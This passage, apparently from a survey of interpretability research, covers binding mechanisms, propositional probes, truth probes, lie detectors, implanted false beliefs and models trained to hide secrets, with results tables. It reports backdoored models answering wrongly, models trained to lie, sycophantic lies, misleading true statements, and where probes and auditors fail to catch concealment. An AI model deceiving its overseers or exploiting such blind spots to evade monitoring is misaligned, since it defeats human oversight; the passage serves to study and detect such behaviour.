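Ordering IDs also become less useful as a text gets longer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 such pairs or triples in the prompt, position largely determined the answer for the first and last ones but explained only about 20 percent of the behavior for those in the middle. There, the models also used a "lexical" mechanism, which finds the answer through the queried word it is paired with, and a "reflexive" mechanism, which uses a direct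 pointer to the answer.

For one model and task, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared formulas that predict the model's probabilities after an intervention. A formula combining all three mechanisms scored 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect. A formula that always selected the indicated position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely, partly because it ignored how the position signal spreads to neighboring groups. The account by Prakash and colleagues may well be right for two characters, and it also held for three in a simpler test on Qwen, but a long document with dozens of people probably requires a more complicated account.

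### Two things called belief

The word "belief" can refer to a model's record of what a character thinks, drawn from the text, or to what the model itself treats as true. Suppose a story says that Anna believes Paris is in Germany. A model that reports her view correctly has recorded a false claim, but finding that claim in its activations doesn't show that the model treats it as true. A model could also fail to track what Anna thinks and still correctly place Paris in France.

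The model's record of Bob's drink comes from the prompt, while what it has learned about Paris is stored in its weights. The lookback explains only how the model retrieves the record of Bob's drink.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book that reviews this research, reports that Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on two 7-billion-parameter models and could read the protagonist's belief and the true state of affairs separately. The book describes this as a distinction between self and other. But the "true state of affairs" also comes from the story, so it need not be the models' own view. The experiment shows that the models represent two accounts from the text separately.

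Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for a separation between a character's beliefs and reality inside three 7-billion-parameter models. Their prompts state that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is actually red. They found a small set of directions that holds the color. Swapping its contents changed answers about reality 89 to 95 percent as much as answers about Anna's belief. These directions did not mark the color as a belief. A different set of directions, at the position where the question is asked, selected which of the two colors the model reported. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of this counts as belief.

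The mechanism for tracking characters' beliefs may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared false beliefs with two other things that can be out of date, a photograph taken before an object moved and a copied Python list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. They patched every attention head in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one at a time, and recorded how much each patch changed the answer. The heads that registered a mismatch with the current state were much the same in all three tasks, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90.

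Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of these heads. On questions about beliefs, a direction computed from photographs moved the model 23.2 logits toward the other answer, compared with 20.9 for a direction computed from beliefs and 15.6 for one computed from Python code. Transfer to the code task was weaker, at 36 to 39 percent of the effect of the direction computed from code. They leave open whether the model also has parts that handle only beliefs.

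A model that deceives someone has to keep track of what that person knows, so Prakash and colleagues hope that recognizing this process inside the model could help expose deception. They did not test this idea. If the same heads are active when a model works on ordinary code, a detector that relied only on their activity would raise many false alarms.

### Reading the model's picture of the situation

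A more practical tool comes from research on *binding*, the process by which a model connects a name with its attributes. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the model has to represent which person lives in which country. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding to read whole statements, such as "Alice lives in Laos", from a model's activations.

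They built on the earlier finding that the activation at a word is roughly a sum of two vectors:

$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f_{\text{Alice}} + b_1, \qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = f_{\text{Laos}} + b'_1$$

The $f$ vectors represent the words, and the $b$ vectors indicate that they belong together. Bob and Peru have another matching pair, $b_2$ and $b'_2$. Ordinary probes can decode the words, but pairing them correctly requires knowing which directions carry the $b$ vectors.

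To find these directions, Feng and colleagues first erased the pairing by moving the two people's $b$ vectors to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. The model could then only guess, so it gave the right country a probability of about 0.5. They then asked which small changes, $x$ to the names and $y$ to the countries, would restore the right answer when made together. If $F(x,y)$ is the average probability of the right answer, the matrix

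$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

captures these joint effects. The 50 strongest directions in $H$, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to swap which person went with which country.

The complete *propositional probe* finds the names, countries, foods and occupations in a text and assigns each country, food and occupation to the name that matches it best along the 50 directions. Feng and colleagues tested it on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text described two people's countries, favorite foods and occupations. The researchers trained the probe on simple template sentences and also tested it on short stories and Spanish translations, although they used some stories and translations to set its detection thresholds.

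They compared the probe with asking the model directly, both in normal conditions and in two settings designed to make it answer wrongly. In one, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." In the other, they had trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as a hidden backdoor might. The table gives the overlap between the reported and true facts (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) and, in parentheses, the share of texts with all six facts right and no extra ones.

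| Setting | Text | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Templates | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.99 (0.97) |
| Normal | Stories | 0.98 (0.93) | 0.90 (0.55) |
| Normal | Spanish | 0.78 (0.40) | 0.78 (0.26) |
| "Opposite" instruction | Templates | 0.49 (0.07) | 0.99 (0.98) |
| "Opposite" instruction | Stories | 0.48 (0.04) | 0.90 (0.55) |
| "Opposite" instruction | Spanish | 0.51 (0.06) | 0.76 (0.24) |
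| Backdoor | Spanish | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.09) |

The instruction hardly affected the probe, and the backdoor reduced its accuracy only somewhat. A score of 0.68 is about what the probe would get by reporting five of the six facts correctly and one wrongly. The binding directions were essential, since replacing them with random directions lowered the score on templates from 0.99 to 0.33.

The instruction is a mild test, because a model can obey it without misreading anything. The backdoor is closer to what worries overseers, because nothing in the text reveals that the answers will be wrong. In both settings the model represented the facts, but its answers did not reflect them. This is the best argument so far for the practical use of this line of work, because knowing how a model binds names to attributes gave researchers a way to check its answers.

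The probe would still make a poor alarm. On ordinary stories, the model got all six facts right in 93 percent of texts and the probe did in 55 percent, so the probe must have disagreed with a correct model in at least 38 percent of texts. Feng and colleagues also found that the matching score did not clearly separate the second and third people in a text about three people.

More fundamentally, all these facts come from the prompt. If a document falsely gives Italy as Carol's home, an accurate probe will output Italy. Such a probe can detect when a model's answer departs from the document, but detecting when the document contradicts what the model learned in training requires a different kind of probe.

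Binding itself can also fail. In another test, texts stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female occupations. Both the model's answers and the probe were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, though the probe was much less biased. Part of the bias therefore seems to affect how the model pairs the words, before anyone asks a question.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, repeated this test with a different method and nearly eliminated the gap, with 95 percent accuracy on texts that fit the stereotype and 94 percent on texts that didn't. Their main finding is that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B arrange bindings in a rough grid, with one axis for the person or thing and another for the relation. The original probe infers the relation from the kind of attribute, so it would treat any country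 as a place of residence and could not distinguish where someone was born from where they live now. The relation axis addresses this weakness. However, the grid's location shifts between topics, and directions learned on one topic worked well on another only after Dai and colleagues corrected for the shift.

Probes may have even more trouble reading a situation that changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on texts in which objects move in and out of boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes found no consistent record at the final position of what all the boxes contained. One possible reason, suggested by the lookback, is that the model works out a box's current contents only when a question asks for them, so there may be no complete record for a probe to read beforehand.

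## Probing for what the model itself holds true

Researchers train *truth probes* to find out what a model itself treats as true. These classifiers use the model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. The wording of "The city of Paris is in France" does not show whether the sentence is true, so a probe that classifies it correctly must rely on knowledge stored in the model's weights.

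### Training a truth probe

Researchers first collect statements that they know to be true or false. They run each one through the model and record the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer, usually at the last token, because only there has the model read the whole statement. A linear probe then learns a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

matches the labels as closely as possible. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the probe never sees the text.

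In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an early truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell that uses a small neural network rather than a single direction. They trained the probe on statements about six of seven topics, such as animals, companies and inventions, and tested it on the remaining topic. On Meta's LLaMA 30B, the probe was right between 69 and 97 percent of the time.

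A flexible probe can reach a high score by memorizing its training examples. To check for this, researchers typically use a *control task*, in which they give each word or item a fixed random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Only memorization can produce a good score on random labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If selectivity is low, the accuracy on the real labels may come mostly from the probe's own memorization.

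Even a selective probe shows only that the model's activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's predictions, but the uncle neither believes them nor acts on them. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as the swap of "spider" for "ant".

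### Looking for beliefs without labels

Another problem with labels is that they record what people think is true, while an overseer wants to know what the model treats as true, possibly on questions that nobody can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) therefore introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Without using labels, CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that is logically consistent, so that a statement and its negation get opposite truth values.

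CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and completes each one both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". To hide which word came last, it subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". The probe then assigns the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimizes

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

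averaged over all questions. The first term is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalizes it for lacking confidence.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7 percent. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading scored better. A useless probe would therefore still get at least 50 percent.

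They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models resisted this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent when it was asked directly. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. An overseer would hope for this result, but it comes from one model. Many of the questions were self-contained, such as whether a film review is positive or what a passage says, so the "latent knowledge" they tested was often information from the prompt.

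### Many things are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking knowledge. Any way of sorting questions into two groups defines a feature $h$ that is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has a consistency loss of $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$. Its confidence loss is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. So a probe that sorts questions by whether they contain the letter "q" can have as low a loss as one that answers them correctly.

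The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes perfectly identified which word had been added. Two simpler methods based on the largest differences between activations also identified the word.

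In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, on the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though Farquhar and colleagues note that they may only have detected whether the two mentions of "positive" or "negative" matched. In another version, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave her wrong answer about companies.

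Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the correct information was present, but nothing in CCS favored it over other prominent information. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying assumption that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent difference is knowledge, but this is not guaranteed.

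Burns and colleagues could answer that truth satisfies many more logical rules than this one, and that a stricter test would exclude random words. Farquhar and colleagues expect that to help with random words but not with Alice. Representing what different political groups or cultures believe would help a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. This seems to rule out finding a model's beliefs by consistency alone.

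### The word "not"

Probes trained with labels have a similar problem. Their training statements have to be simple and uncontroversial, and on such statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to check online. Levinstein and Herrmann tried to separate truth from these properties by testing their probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the percentage of correct answers about scientific facts.

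| Layer | Ordinary statements | Negations, with none in training | Negations, with some in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

For the last column, the training data included the ordinary form of every test statement, along with negated statements about companies. The probes still did little better than chance. CCS did no better, with 50 to 57 percent accuracy on pairs of statements and their negations. At the last layer, it gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without "not" and 0.04 to statements with it, so it had mostly learned to detect the negation.

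Scores below 50 percent suggest that the labeled probes picked up something like whether the words belong together, as "earth" and "sun" do with or without "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether probes fail on negation depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities separated true and false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 on. But between layers 4 and 10 it got nearly all the negated statements backwards, and it generalized well to them only from the middle layers. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of their model. Their more flexible probes and less uniform statements may also have contributed.

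### Changing what a model labels as true

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives the best defense of truth probes, combining better data with causal tests. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements about city locations, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or opposite versions. They then used activation patching on LLaMA-2-13B to find which values made the model switch its label from "FALSE" to "TRUE" when "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was changed to a statement about Toronto. They found groups of these values at the city's name, at the end of the prompt, and over the statement's last word and full stop. They looked for a truth direction in this last group.

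Their preferred direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the larger models, directions learned only from number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked such results against a classifier given only the wording of the statements. On the transfer from numbers to Spanish words, this classifier scored 0.49, and the published probes scored 0.97. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements, the 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.07, hardly better than the wording classifier's 0.00, and the 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.55. A probe therefore needs training statements that separate truth from surface patterns, and even then larger models give better results.

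For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark took directions learned on one topic and added them to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words. If $D$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A score of 1 means the model labels the shifted false statements as confidently as it labels true ones. The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-13B.

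| Training statements | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negations | Ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The methods in the first three rows classify Spanish words about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of whether its direction affects the model. The first row is good evidence that the model uses the direction, because a direction learned from cities changed the model's judgments about vocabulary.

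The last row weakens this somewhat, because its direction came from text with no factual content and only separates likely next words from unlikely ones. It may have worked because true statements about Spanish words are also the ones to which the model assigns high probability (the correlation was 0.95 in the 70-billion-parameter model). But likelihood can't explain all the results. After "The city of Paris is not in", the larger model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. False negated statements are therefore often more likely than true ones, and probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on such data.

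The prompts also asked the model to label statements as true or false, so the experiment shows that the direction matters when a model judges truth on request, but not that it guides what the model says at other times. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Probes would be most useful where they reveal something the model's answers don't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some scoring method ranks the possible answers:

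$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

An external method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while an internal method can also use its activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method gives an average $K$ that is higher, by a statistically meaningful margin, than that of every external method.

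They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal method was a linear probe trained on other questions. The external methods were the probability the model assigned to the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

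The probe's average $K$ was higher in every model and for every kind of fact. The gap averaged 40 percent and ranged from 14 percent in Llama 3 8B to 57 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Llama's gap was small mainly because asking it to verify an answer worked well, so a better question may reveal some of the knowledge a model doesn't otherwise express. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the study tried only three.

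One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in Gemma's 1,000 sampled answers, yet the probe ranked it first. For 7.2 percent of all questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent, but the probe ranked the correct answers above every wrong one.

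The probe can recognize a correct answer only if it is given one. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. It would have reached 32.0 percent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a similar distinction without probes. It tests whether a model has stored a fact by asking it to reproduce the fact in its original Wikipedia context, and it identifies recall, not storage, as the main bottleneck.

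### Planting a belief

With real facts, a probe for truth and a probe for the model's beliefs give the same answer whenever the model is right. Implanting a false fact makes their answers differ. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) implanted false claims of varying plausibility in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, or that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

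They compared three ways of implanting a claim. The first was a persuasive instruction in the prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer editing method in the tradition of ROME. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trained the model further on a mix of ordinary web text and 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true.

An ordinary belief affects more than direct answers, so the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Claims learned from synthetic documents usually passed these tests. Editing did poorly on all the tests, often changing one consequence of a fact without the others, which fits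 ROME's one-directional edits. Models given the claim in a prompt used it in their work but often abandoned it when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. After synthetic document training, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. This is evidence that truth probes track the model's state, not just the facts. But the probe gave much the same result for claims introduced by prompting, which the model abandoned when challenged. A positive reading may therefore mean only that the model is treating a statement as true for now.

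In a stricter test, researchers checked whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 they had not implanted, and trained probes with one of the 60 topics held out each time. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible ones from before. Detecting a false claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probes relied partly on how ordinary a claim sounded.

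Some implanted beliefs were inconsistent. The model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. No single probe reading could describe that state accurately.

*Social Priors* (2026) used a truth direction in a similar way on models trained to accept one of several descriptions of the world. It used the same direction, taken from the original Qwen3-32B, for every model. In all 12 cases that allowed the test, negating a claim lowered its score if the claim came from the world the model had learned and raised its score if the claim came from a rejected one. On ordinary held-out statements, the direction ranked a true statement above a false one at least 94 percent of the time in every model. But at a threshold that allowed 1 percent false positives, the median true-positive rate was only 50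 percent.

### When the setting changes

Further training on documents left that probe largely intact, but other changes do more damage. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions work mainly for recalled facts. When a statement requires counting or arithmetic, as in "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", the directions appear later in the model and generalize less well. Probing here works better on stored knowledge than on problems that need no outside facts, whereas circuit analysis usually shows the opposite pattern. Asking the model to assess correctness also changed the directions and sometimes improved their generalization.

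*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The probes transferred better to such lies in base models, before the training that turns them into the chat assistants people use. That training seems to move sycophancy away from the direction the probes rely on.

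Role-play causes similar trouble, so opinions like Alice's are a problem for labeled probes too. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight published probes on these responses, and many failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character.

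A probe can fail even when the information it was trained to detect is still present. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews cases in which truth remained linearly readable after a probe failed, and describes work suggesting that a new context rotates and rescales the truth direction. Researchers could then train a new probe, but they would need labeled examples from the new context. Activation probes in general also perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

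*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and the detectors improved as the models became more capable. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to state the opposite of what they believe. Another model that read the liars' written reasoning still scored 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the liars' beliefs. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably mislead people with statements that aren't false, which leaves a lie detector no falsehood to find.

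### Does any of this count as belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each requirement to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Truth probes meet this requirement on simple facts, but accuracy is hard to check on disputed questions, which are often the ones people most want to ask.

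*Coherence* means that a probe's readings are logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. The early probes did badly on negation. Probes trained on both statements and their negations do better, but Farquhar and colleagues showed that coherence alone is weak evidence that a probe has found what the model holds true.

*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the model's internal state works across subjects. A direction that reverses from one subject to another fails this test, as the direction for number comparisons did in the smaller LLaMA-2 model. The transfer from numbers to Spanish words succeeded, but the results on arithmetic, sycophancy and role-play suggest that uniformity is limited.

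*Use* means that the state guides what the model does. Marks and Tegmark provide the best evidence for this, though only for labeling statements as true or false on request. Slocum and colleagues showed that claims implanted in a model influence the code and estimates it produces. They did not show that this influence passes through the state their probe reads.

There is a fair case that large models have a belief-like state for simple factual statements. The case is much weaker for situations where an overseer would want a lie detector.

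### Probes and circuits

A circuit search measures components by their effect on the output, so it has little to measure when the model stores an answer but almost never gives it. A probe can still identify that answer if someone supplies it as a candidate. Researchers can also use one direction to score statements on many subjects with little effort, whereas they usually have to find a new circuit for each kind of prompt.

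But a probe doesn't explain how the model compares "Chicago" and "Canada" with what it has stored. Patching shows that the result reaches the end of the statement, but the steps before that are as poorly understood as the lookup of an athlete's sport. Without understanding those steps, researchers can't predict which changes of context will disrupt the probe, so they have to test it on labeled examples from each new setting. They usually have no such examples for a model that may have learned to deceive them.

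## Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can get labeled examples of concealment by choosing a secret and training a model to hide it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model organism this way and tested whether reading the models' activations helps an auditor find the secret.

### A word, a gender and an encoded instruction

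The simplest model plays a game like Taboo, giving clues to a word such as "gold" without saying it. Cywiński and colleagues made it from Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model. In 300 training conversations, the assistant gives hints (for example, that alchemists dreamed of making it from lead) and rejects wrong guesses. In another 150, it refuses demands to reveal the word. "Gold" never appears in the data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. The researchers trained separate models for "gold", "moon" and "cloud".

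The second kind, also based on Gemma, hides the user's gender. It was trained on 500 questions whose best answers depend on gender, and on 225 examples that mostly teach it to deny knowing the user's gender. For example, when the user asks how much iron to eat, the training answer is 18 mg a day in one version and 8 mg in the other.

The third kind, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives its secret in the prompt. Each question comes with an instruction, such as to answer in the style of a telegram. The instruction is written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The model learned from about 43,000 examples to follow the encoded instruction, and from 5,000 more not to reveal it. The task is nearly self-contained, although the model needs a stored skill to decode the instruction.

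After training, all three kinds used their secrets about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret openly.

The auditor is a smaller language model that is told what kind of secret to look for. In each trial it receives one prompt, the reply, and the output of one reading technique. It makes one guess at the word or the gender. For the encoded instruction it makes five guesses, another model rates how close each one is to the real instruction, and the best rating counts. A score of 50 on the instruction therefore reflects how close the best guesses were, not the share of instructions the auditor identified. The baseline is an auditor that receives only the prompt and the reply.

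### Reading the secret from inside

Two of the techniques produce lists of tokens. One applies the logit lens at a middle layer, and the other lists the tokens whose initial encodings are most similar to the activation at that layer. Two other techniques use a sparse autoencoder. Both rank its features by activity, with a penalty for features that are often active on ordinary text. One then gives the auditor written descriptions of the top features, and the other gives the tokens closest to those features.

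Cywiński and colleagues also had to choose which tokens to read. They chose the markers that open the assistant's turn for the secret word, words like "I" and "my" in the user's message for gender, and the encoded text for the instruction.

They used ordinary prompts, which ask for a hint or for everyday information, and direct prompts, which demand the secret. The table shows the auditor's scores out of 100. Guessing the gender at random would score 50.

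| What the auditor gets | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Most similar tokens | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Feature descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
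| Feature tokens | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Best prompting technique | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

The auditor identifies the secret word from the model's hint alone 42 percent of the time, and adding token readouts doubles that rate. The readouts come from a position before the reply begins, so the model has already called up the word before it starts writing the hint. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readouts from the original Gemma. These misled the auditor and lowered its accuracy to between 9 and 30 percent, so the gain comes from the planted secret.

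No technique worked well for all three secrets. Feature descriptions were by far the best for gender but hardly helped with the instruction. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which technique to trust.

The last row of the table covers techniques that use only the model's text input and output. On direct prompts, the best of them beat every internal technique for all three secrets. The paper's abstract says internal reading was the most effective approach for the secret word, but the detailed results for direct prompts don't support this. Prompting did poorly only on the word, possibly because training had suppressed that particular English word. Internal reading therefore has some practical use here, but an auditor could have done better without it for two of the three secrets.

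A model trained only on its secret may be unusually easy to interpret. The training data for all three kinds of model includes ten turns of unrelated chat for every turn that teaches the secret, which may reduce this problem.

### When there may be nothing to read

The best score for the secret word fell from 85.1 on requests for hints to 4.1 on direct demands. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret at all. It has to represent gold to give a hint about it, but it can decline just by recognizing that someone is asking for the secret word. If "gold" isn't active when the model declines, even a perfect reading technique won't find it.

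When GPT-2 small reliably prefers "Mary" to "John" in a self-contained task, information that distinguishes the two names must have reached the last position, so researchers know there is something to find. The same is true of ordinary recall, because a model that answers "Paris" must have represented Paris by the end. But a model trained to keep a secret can give the same refusal whether the secret is "gold" or "moon", so the refusal doesn't show that information about the secret reached the last position.

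Circuit analysis has the same problem, because swapping "gold" for "moon" can't change a refusal that doesn't depend on either word. A circuit search would find whatever produces the refusal and could miss the secret.

The problem didn't arise with the other two secrets. Direct questions didn't make the encoded instruction harder to read, and most readouts of it improved. The prompt always contains the encoded text, and the model seems to decode it while reading, whatever the question. Readouts of the user's gender also held up, even though that secret comes from the weights. A question about "my gender" may be enough to make the model retrieve the answer. So where a secret is stored may matter less than whether the situation makes the model use it.

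Cywiński and colleagues inferred from the low scores that the secret was inactive and didn't measure this separately. One of their examples, picked for clarity, shows "gold" near the top of the readout during a refusal, so the word is active at least some of the time. A low score could also mean that the secret was active in a form these techniques can't read.

### Asking another model what the activations mean

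Results from a newer technique suggest that the older ones did miss something. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by further training a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation vector $v$ from the other model to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

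$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so the oracle can handle vectors from different layers. The oracle's training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after those that produced the activations. All the activations came from the original model, so the oracle was not trained on any from a model with a planted secret.

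Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on the three kinds of secret-keeping model, using the direct prompts. The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier internal technique. On the encoded instruction it scored 59, compared with 52, still far below the best prompting technique. So in some of the cases where earlier techniques missed the secret word, the word must have been active in the model and the techniques failed to read it. In the remaining 79 percent, the word may have been inactive, or the oracle may have missed it too.

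Oracles have faults of their own. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list three:

- They invent details.
- They give answers too vague to check.
- They can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which reveals nothing that the text itself wouldn't.

A secret word that the prompt never mentions is a good test in this respect, because reconstructing the prompt doesn't give the word away.

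Bauer and colleagues retrained the oracle, mainly with better questions and activations from several layers at once. Its score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, though they call the capability gains marginal. They expect better results from a related method, natural language autoencoders.

A simpler remedy for invented answers is to ask several times. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right in 46.6 percent of cases. (The setup differed from that of Karvonen and colleagues, so this isn't directly comparable with their 21 percent.) When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. An auditor could use the consistent answers, as long as nobody takes inconsistent ones as a sign that the model has no secret.

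### The same quirk, trained in different ways

All these scores come from models with planted secrets, so the scores depend partly on how the researchers planted the secrets. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian dishes when discussing food, or bringing up submarines when discussing military topics.

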